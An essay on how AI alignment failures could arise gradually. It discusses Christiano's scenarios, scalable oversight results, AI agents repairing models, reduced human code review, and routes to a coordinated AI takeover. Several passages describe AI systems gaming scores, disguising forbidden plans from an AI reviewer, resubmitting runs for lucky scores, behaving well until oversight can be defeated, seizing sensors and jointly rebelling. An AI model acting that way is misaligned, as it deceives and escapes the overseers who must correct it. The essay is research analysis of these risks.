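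Rohin Shah "somewhat" expected that people would solve even the first of the 2019 stories by default. He thought the story assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now while everything around it improved. An AI adviser could help Bob think through what kind of society he wants, just as another AI could help a campaign win his vote. But someone would have to train the adviser to pursue that goal, which is hard to measure. When another commenter suggested that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue such goals, Christiano agreed that nothing about AI rules this out, but thought that achieving it would in a real sense require solving alignment. A developer who trained Bob's adviser on whether users felt better informed would again be training an AI on a proxy.

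A commenter called SoerenMind made the optimistic case by induction. Suppose people have an AI system that is somewhat smarter than they are and somewhat aligned. It helps them build a slightly smarter and better aligned system, which helps them build the next. If every step works, they can safely reach any level of capability, and the only hard part is getting the first system. SoerenMind called the assumption behind the steps a big one. A somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, so the plan is most plausible if people can check the system's solutions.

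### Christiano's answers

Christiano agreed with more of this than his stories suggest. In 2019 his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought most ways of corrupting a sensor involve stages that show some hint of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but only late.

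A reader commenting on the 2021 story asked why its safety researchers didn't have AI advisers propose better alignment methods and criticize each other's proposals. Christiano replied that developers in the story do train their systems with methods like this, or with better ones invented by then, but that it isn't clear any of them changes the main dynamic. Training that relies on AI critics still rewards whatever the critics and their human judges approve of, so it helps only as far as their judgment can be trusted.

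His remaining disagreement with the optimists is about whether AI systems will improve alignment faster than other AI systems make the world harder to understand. He expected real people to have much more time, measured by how much thinking gets done, than the characters in his story, and to make much more progress. Even under the story's assumptions, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would solve alignment, or help people reach a safer political order, before events became incomprehensible.

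### Weak judges and strong systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, usually with help from other AI systems. One of the best-known is debate. Suppose an official has to decide whether to approve a bridge but can't follow the 500-page engineering report. One AI system argues that the bridge is safe and another argues that it isn't. The critic points to one calculation, the defender has to justify it, and they continue until the official only has to judge a small point. Debate works if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Other methods break a task into parts that people can judge separately, or give a human judge a team of AI assistants and train the next system on the verdicts they reach together.

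Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how such supervision changes with the gap in capability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". Every model played in both roles, and its results gave it an Elo rating for each, as in chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

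$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two models. A general gap of 400 points means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. From the fitted trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap:

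| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among the villagers and eliminates them | Works out who the killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a program | Audits the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

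The rates generally fall as the gap widens. The rate for debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

Other results were more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra capability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini, so making the Guard more capable is worthwhile. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdini more, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard than weaker models' working backdoors. Even the strongest Houdinis got past the weakest Guards only about half the time, so the 10 per cent estimate probably depends on extending the trend beyond the games played.

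These estimates already assume that people choose the best number of intermediate steps, with each trusted system supervising a slightly stronger one. This is SoerenMind's induction with a probability attached to each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, extra capability helps both equally, and people want to supervise a system 800 points above the one they trust now. The model of Engels and colleagues then gives:

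| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but they also mean more steps, each with its own chance of failure. Past a certain point, adding steps increases the overall risk. The induction works only if the chance of failure becomes tiny at every step, and making the steps small doesn't guarantee that.

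Even a small risk of failure adds up when it is repeated often enough. If each new generation of AI brings a 5 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to about one half after 13 or 14 generations. That would take more than a decade if a new generation arrived every year, but less than five years if one arrived every four months. A gradualist can fairly object that most failures of oversight wouldn't be permanent, and that people who noticed one could repeat the step.

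The games are also far from real supervision. Researchers assigned the models their roles, and the debaters never colluded against the judge, though real systems might. On the other hand, every Houdini was trying to win, whereas many systems that game a proxy have no plan to escape oversight. Ordinary checks may work better against those systems.

### Can automated researchers repair other models?

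*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI can do the repairs. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

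The score combined three to five public tests of the fault. For each test it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions from each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third test therefore scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it one third. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

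The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for follow-up still worked on larger models. In most cases they also reduced the fault in Petri, an automated audit that probes a model over several turns of conversation. Optimizing for a single test instead of several did not produce improvements that carried over, as Goodhart's law would predict.

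The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas, taking about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

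The experiment closest to the induction used Claude Sonnet 5 agents to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agents raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the agents were optimizing for the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

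The agents did try to game their score. An AI monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a test, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only the lucky resubmissions gained anything, and no detected cheat became a reported result.

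The measure was well defended. The agents couldn't see the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and the operating system kept the unseen test out of reach. Still, the 2.4 per cent figure counts only the cheating that was detected. The monitor ran on the same model as most of the agents, so it might have missed tricks that the agents themselves wouldn't have recognised as cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

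Chen and colleagues also describe two limits that matter more for Christiano's stories. Agents can improve a score only if somebody has written a test, which nobody can do for a fault they don't yet know about. And the experiment moved quickly because each attempt took half an hour. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so each repair would take much longer to assess. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, which would give capability the advantage in the race Christiano described.

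### Reviewers with too much to read

AI assistance also has to reach the people who approve the work. In software companies, a programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it goes into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

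The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many as before. Automated review covered more than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The company's measure recorded the faster output but not this change in who was checking it.

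Quality did not visibly suffer, since developers had to undo or repair finished changes no more often than before. This may mean that the AI systems wrote good code and the automated reviewers worked, in which case the company saved its engineers some tedious work. But the record would look the same if there were faults that nobody had noticed. Human oversight shrank without anyone planning it, because output doubled and reviewers had no extra time to check it.

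*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. People would most want to understand changes to this kind of code, because it helps to build the next AI systems.

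AI can also make reviewers better, as Rohin Shah expected. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on it were valid. Between 13 and 23 per cent let AI generate review comments on its own. Most of these developers still used AI to support their judgment, though the interviews suggest that the growing volume of work was pushing them towards automated review.

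### Is checking easier than producing?

Every version of the optimistic reply depends on people being able to tell a good repair from one that only looks good. In many fields, checking a repair is much easier than finding it. A mathematical proof may take years to discover and an afternoon to check. SoerenMind thought that if alignment were like this, supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway, so this case was less worrying. But AI help would still be valuable. Chen's agents searched through roughly 150 methods for each fault and could test each one quickly, which few human teams could match.

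*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important parts of alignment research involve tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding whether test results mean that a new model is safe to release. Experiments have shown that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead its evaluators, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain in research done by AI to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden misconduct in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

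A collection of sound studies can mislead people too. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be honest or secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 1,024 to 1. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as one study and the odds are only 2 to 1. Studies by copies of one AI system are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer could check all ten without noticing that they do.

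Scientists in other fields recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "ether", and gave up the idea when experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is strong for a model that could do irreversible harm at once, but weaker for today's models, because people have mostly been able to learn from their failures. For instance, when OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor safety research, they could still build matched tests and measure the problem.

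Christiano argues that checking might keep up even as AI systems become highly capable. If an AI system writes a thousand messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead its reader most effectively, an equally capable system on the reader's side could make the same prediction and warn them. On this view, recognizing manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. But the reader's system must also be trustworthy, and people would have to establish that by some other means. Christiano also accepts that in his 2021 story, machines eventually make plans by leaps of intuition that people could check only through prohibitively expensive simulations or experiments.

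The answer therefore depends on whether checking a proposed repair stays easier than producing it, for the people who must approve it and at the speed repairs arrive. If it does, each improvement in AI also improves correction, and Shulman's better outcome is plausible. Otherwise, more assistance gives people more repairs that they can't tell apart from successful gaming. Repairs for flattery and the other faults that Chen's agents worked on are mostly easier to check than to produce today, because researchers had already built tests for those faults. A developer deciding whether to trust a more capable successor also has to consider faults that have no test.

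## When would correction come too late, and would the end be sudden?

A repair that people have found and checked can still come too late if making it has become too disruptive. The fourth gradualist claim is that AI systems remain correctable throughout. Dependence alone doesn't refute it, since people already depend on many things they couldn't switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions or losing control temporarily doesn't count. For the claim of correctability to fail, something would have to stop people from correcting a known fault year after year.

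### How people could know about a fault and leave it alone

Christiano's 2019 post doesn't make clear why people never get back on course. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tries to explain this, partly by comparing AI with electricity. Suppose researchers found that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. Clarke expects that some people would look for ways to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but that nobody would turn the power off. Doing so would destabilize society and make war more likely, so even a government that accepted the findings might have good reason to refuse.

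*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how AI could reach the same position. Once firms have to compete with automated rivals, they need more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove it from markets and infrastructure without risking collapse. A government that removed it from the armed forces would leave the country vulnerable.

Human skill also disappears. A society in which AI systems did most medical and legal work would probably save money by closing most of its medical and law schools. The loss can begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that once people expect AI to take over a task, students have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train anyone. A hospital that later wanted human specialists again would have to find people to teach them, and could then wait more than a decade for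 them to finish training.

Some people profit from leaving a fault uncorrected. Clarke notes that Facebook knew about its problems with user data and viral misinformation in the 2016 American election, yet spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, when regulators were trying to bring in new rules. Other people would be worse off if they corrected a fault on their own. A police chief may realize that the department's predictive software is biased against people of colour, but dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and damage the chief's career.

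In a comment on the police example, Rohin Shah wrote that he wasn't sure people would, on reflection, choose more crime and higher costs to have only human bias. Clarke agreed this was a good point. It illustrates another obstacle on Clarke's list, which also appears in Christiano's story. People can honestly doubt whether anything is wrong, and only defenders of the AI systems can point to rising figures.

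AI systems may also resist correction themselves, because switching them off would lower their scores. How much they could do depends on how far ahead they plan. An automated police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day won't plan a ten-year campaign, though it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into a replacement.

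Lobbying, rivalry and doubt mostly delay correction. Dependence and resistance could make the failure permanent, and Shah thinks they are the main reasons to expect a permanent failure. But if people leave a fault alone for ordinary political reasons, it can later reach a point where fixing it would do too much damage.

### Climate, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looks for the same pressures in history. With climate change, individual companies gained by burning fossil fuels even though everyone would be worse off. Five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s. Some of the damage is now irreversible, but, as Clarke says, this is because of the physics of the climate. The case is good evidence that people delay correction but weaker evidence that they lose the ability to correct.

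Farming is a better example of dependence. It arguably made most people's lives worse for thousands of years, bringing epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute some of the evidence. Farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers. After a few generations, farmers could not have gone back to hunting and gathering, because there were too many people to feed and they had lost the skills. Yet they could still choose how to farm and govern themselves, so a change can be irreversible without anyone losing control of the future.

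The Māori did lose control of New Zealand. They were its only inhabitants in 1769, and trade with the British at first made them better off. Each tribe needed guns, because tribes without them were devastated in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and went to war, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future. Shah thought this was surprisingly close to how he would expect AI to go wrong. However, the British had their own aims from the start, so the case is more like the arrival of a rival power than the gaming of a measure.

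Even this loss was partly reversible. In 1975, New Zealand set up a tribunal to hear Māori claims, and the government has since returned some land and paid compensation. But the Māori depended on the people who had gained power being willing to give some of it back.

Clarke chose these cases because they fit, and suggests looking for others in which the same pressures did not lead to a permanent result. One is leaded petrol, whose makers profited from it and disputed the evidence of harm, but refiners could produce petrol without lead, and people kept their cars. For AI, the substitute might be human workers or another AI system without the same fault, so correction need not mean giving up AI. Correction becomes much harder if every available system has the fault and nobody remembers how to do the work.

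### An illustration of the timing

This example uses invented numbers to show how the timing works. Suppose proxy gaming does 1 unit of harm in the first year, and the harm grows by 50 per cent a year. Reversing it would cause a one-time loss, which is 4 units at the start, and people act as soon as one year's harm exceeds that loss.

| Year | Yearly harm | Cost of reversal, growing 20% a year | Cost of reversal, doubling every year |
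|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 256 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 14.3 | 512 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 24.8 | 4,096 |

If the cost of reversal grows by 20 per cent a year, harm overtakes it after

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(1.5/1.2)} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}.$$

People correct the fault once a year's harm exceeds the cost of reversal, although they have put up with a good deal of harm by then. If that cost doubles every year, the harm never overtakes it. The harm is just as visible and grows just as fast, but the case for acting weakens because reversal costs 4 times a year's harm at the start and about 71 times after ten years.

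These figures assume that people see all the harm. If they see only half, correction in the milder case comes after about 9.3 years, when the true harm is about 44 units a year instead of about 12.

The rule is also short-sighted, since it compares a single year's harm with a one-time cost. Harm over the first three years adds up to 4.75 units, so someone who looked three years ahead would act immediately in both cases. If the cost doubles every year, however, that person has only about seven months before reversal stops being worthwhile, while someone who looked ten years ahead would have nearly twelve years. Looking further ahead postpones the deadline, but no fixed horizon removes it.

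The illustration also treats reversal as all or nothing. Suppose that in year 3, with the cost doubling, one industry causes half of the harm but accounts for only a twentieth of the cost of reversal. Correcting that industry would prevent about 1.7 units of harm a year at a cost of 1.6 units, which is worthwhile even though a complete reversal isn't. Better AI tools might make reversal cheaper over time, but the cost could also jump if, for instance, the last people who understand a system retire. The people harmed may not be the people who would have to pay for reversal.

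### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest why reversal could keep getting harder. People control institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Coffee reaches consumers because they can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their populations. In South Korea and Taiwan, that education helped lead to democracy.

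If AI systems do the work, generate the taxes and fight the wars, these reasons disappear. People may still vote, but the state has less to lose by ignoring them. Terrible governments in the past still needed human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but an automated state might be able to neglect those needs without collapsing.

This could turn a tolerable proxy into a bad one without any AI system cheating. If tax revenue comes from wages, a treasury that tries to maximize it has to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If the revenue comes from data centres, the treasury has much less reason to care about people, even though its target is the same. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them would have growing wealth to spend on influencing it.

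*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed critique of the paper that is presented as rough notes, points out that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. They would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. The result might be a very unequal society, but some people would still be in charge. It is hard to see how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power if truthful AI advisers could warn them. The critique estimates that, if alignment is solved, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

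Defenders of the paper reply that presidents and chief executives already serve the institutions they lead more than they direct those institutions. Like the boards in Critch's story, leaders who stop to consider advice may lose to faster rivals. Critics answer that leaders have selfish reasons to keep their own power, and can act on them without any agreement between rivals. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes surprisingly consistent resistance to the scenario among people who engage thoughtfully with other arguments about AI risk. Even if Kulveit is right, this resistance isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

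The critique also gives a stronger version of the argument, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. To compete, people have to use AI systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own ends and return only a little to users. New ideologies justify this, and those who object look like political enemies. The critique finds this scenario coherent but unlikely on such a scale. The scenario also requires AI systems that are somewhat misaligned without actively seeking power, much like systems that game a proxy. Kulveit's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why partial alignment failures become hard to reverse than as a case that the danger would remain if alignment were solved.

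Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the paper for treating people as passive. The paper describes feedback that makes the problem worse, but little that would slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have bargained for rules on AI. AI is also spreading at different speeds under different laws in the United States, Europe and China, so people in one place might learn from failures in another.

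Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to contain a revolt. Resistance probably helps most early on, because strikes work only while someone still needs the strikers' labor.

### Small harms and a final blow

Jedlička also discusses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes decisive AI risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms build up and interact. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each weakens the institutions that would help people recover from the others, until society collapses irreversibly.

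Even if proxy exploitation grows steadily, its final stage may be sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes accumulative risk as a gradual loss of resilience that continues until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. Similarly, a bridge can rust for decades and then fall in seconds under an ordinary lorry. Inspectors would have years of warning if they measured the rust instead of only checking that the bridge was still standing.

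### How soon a takeover would follow

Christiano's stories also become abrupt towards the end. His 2021 story ends with machines seizing the sensors and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene. The first of his 2019 stories contains no such scene, which is why Carl Shulman thought it misled readers.

Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly after people lost control, perhaps about a year later, depending on how early things went wrong. He wrote that Part I "is misleading" in that sense. It describes the last period in which people could have prevented the outcome, and to an onlooker that period might seem very short. He added that if machines had surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

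Christiano had focused on the earlier period partly because he thought the image of killer robots led people to underestimate the problem. Developers could probably train AI systems not to kill people fairly easily, for example by rewarding only actions that look acceptable to people watching on video. He expected the videos to still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. In 2019 he therefore thought that a badly specified goal was not, by itself, a reason to expect AI to kill everyone, and that this danger came from systems with goals other than the ones people had trained them to pursue.

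Shulman reminded Christiano that Christiano himself had described AI systems that tamper with the camera instead of improving what it films. The 2021 story develops this possibility, and a badly specified goal is enough to lead machines to kill people in it. Christiano did not expect a conventional war in either case. He thought people would lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail.

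### Correlated automation failure

Part II of the 2019 post explains how a breakdown could be sudden even if AI had spread gradually. Training tries out a huge number of possible systems, some of which may seek influence, meaning money, resources or control over other systems. Influence is useful for almost any goal, so these systems score well, and they multiply unless people weed them out. As long as people can punish bad behaviour, the best way for such a system to gain influence is to be useful.

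Meanwhile, society automates more of its work. Eventually it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems fail at about the same time. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then cause a few systems to misbehave. The disruption puts other systems in situations unlike those they were trained for, and some of them fail too. Influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating, because they expect to do better after the collapse. Military leaders might give an order that no system carries out.

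In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains why so many systems might turn against people at once. One rogue system is not usually a serious threat, because other AI systems would stop it or alert people. But if the most capable systems have similar training, they may share the same fault. None of them would benefit from rebelling while people are firmly in control, but once a joint takeover becomes possible, all of them may benefit, as long as each expects the others to join in. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup.

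Suppose that each of 100 AI systems will rebel if at least 10 others already have. If a shock makes 9 of them rebel, the remaining 91 keep working and help to repair the damage. If it makes 10 rebel, the other 90 join in. An observer could have seen many shocks that made 9 systems rebel and concluded that the world handles such shocks well.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face joined each other quickly, but they were working on the same test and could read each other's messages. AI systems in banks, hospitals and armies might not share a task or be able to read each other's messages.

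Systems that pursue only a high score could also take part in such a revolt. In the talk, Christiano described reward hacking as one of two routes to a takeover, because systems that had disempowered people could record any score for themselves. In the other route, a system behaves well in training to protect an unrelated goal. He called his conclusions speculative, put their probability in the tens of per cent, and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real. He also thought that people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning at the time of the talk turned against them at once.

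### Gradual causes without gradual harm

Christiano thinks it fairly likely that the gaming won't become worse in visible steps that each give people a warning. In such a progression, a system might flatter its users, then break the tests of its code, then falsify logs, and finally take over a server to hide its mistakes. He reasons that any step people later detect and penalize would lower the system's score, so a system that takes this into account may behave well until it can prevent people from ever recording a low score. He also says that training might instead teach it not to misbehave at all.

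In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared such systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. If an employee fools the manager for a week, the manager can start taking the following month into account, which deals with every deception seen so far but not with longer or more elaborate ones. Filan asked why people would rely on something so transparently silly, and Christiano replied that it might not be obviously silly. The employees would have a clean record, and whether they could ever do something disastrous would remain a complicated factual question, perhaps until it was too late.

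Less patient systems would be safer in this respect. An AI system whose only goal was to control its own computer for 30 seconds would probably cause small, strange failures early on. Christiano thinks these failures could be a great source of evidence if people don't simply train the systems to stop producing them.

Harm that becomes visible faster could either help or hinder correction. Clarke suggests that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. With AI, people may ignore the warnings if events move too slowly, but the first warning might itself be the catastrophe if events move too fast. Clarke is very uncertain which effect is stronger but leans towards thinking faster progress is worse, because institutions respond slowly even when alarmed.

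The stories of gradual failure therefore differ a good deal in what people would see:

| Story | What grows gradually | What people see for most of it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2019 post, Part I | The power of systems that pursue measurable goals | Growing wealth and a vague unease | Control slips away, and a takeover probably follows |
| Christiano's 2019 post, Part II | Dependence on automation, and the number of influence-seeking systems | Useful systems and some local failures | Many systems fail together |
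| Christiano's 2021 story | The skill needed to escape the monitoring | Scandals and repairs, then good news | Machines seize the sensors |
| Critch's production web | The share of the economy that runs without people | Very cheap goods | Companies slowly use up what people need to live |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The replacement of people in work, culture and government | Economic growth, at least for a while | People lose their influence, possibly with no decisive moment |
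| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Many lesser harms | The harms themselves | Society collapses, perhaps after one more shock |

The causes are gradual in every row, but people can track the real harm as it grows in only some rows. In several rows, a sudden turn still happens, but later.

### Extinction, lost control or a worse future

Clarke notes that readers have disagreed about how bad the world in Part I would actually be, and lists four possibilities:

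1. People become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly die out, as insects do in our world.
2. Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds.
3. People live better than today and keep some influence, but can use only about 1 per cent of the resources that humanity might have had in space.
4. People live well because they corrected the proxies along the way, though they still miss part of what they could have had.

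Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third in mind, but doesn't see why it should be the most likely. The first two are plainly catastrophes, while the fourth is only a worse future than people might have had. Whether the third is a catastrophe depends on whether people still have enough influence to change course. Knowing that people live comfortably, or that AI systems make most decisions, doesn't settle this. The critique of Kulveit's paper argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether handing over control would be a catastrophe depends on whether people can take it back, or whether the systems keep serving them so well that they never need to.

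*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might actively exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Proxy gaming leads most directly to the last two, because a system can raise its score at people's expense even if ruling them is not its goal.

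It is less clear that proxy gaming alone would kill everyone. Donald Hobson argued in a comment on Clarke's post that it would if AI systems optimized hard enough, because human existence is a very specific state of the world and would continue only if some system were aiming at it. This fits the theorem that optimization drives everything outside the proxy to its minimum. But developers would almost certainly include human survival in the proxy, since it is one of the easiest things to measure, far easier than whether people are free or understand what is going on. As long as the measurements are accurate, AI systems that pursue them should keep people alive.

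Extinction therefore seems to require a further step, in which AI systems take control of the measurements or pursue goals that nobody measures. That step becomes easier once people have lost control and can no longer prevent it. People might also die because keeping them alive uses resources. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, until food and other necessities became unaffordable even though the economy appeared rich. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi thinks humans would be unlikely to survive long in such a world. The critique argues that extinction is less plausible than a wasted future, because people would try much harder to cooperate if they saw that they were going to die.

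Christiano told Filan that the outcome would depend partly on how people responded. If they tried to switch off systems that ran most of the economy and the armed forces, there could be a violent conflict, which people would probably lose. But he did not expect them to try very hard. By default, he expected the world to drift gradually off course while people understood less and less of it. He compared them to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens and can't discover who is responsible. The resistance that Jedlička expects might save people if it came early, but could start a war if it came late.

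In the same interview, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse on average, counting the futures in which people solve the problem. That could mean a 15 per cent chance of losing nearly everything, or a larger chance of losing less. If people failed at alignment completely, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. His estimate covers every kind of alignment failure, including systems that deceive people to take power, so proxy gaming alone must account for less.
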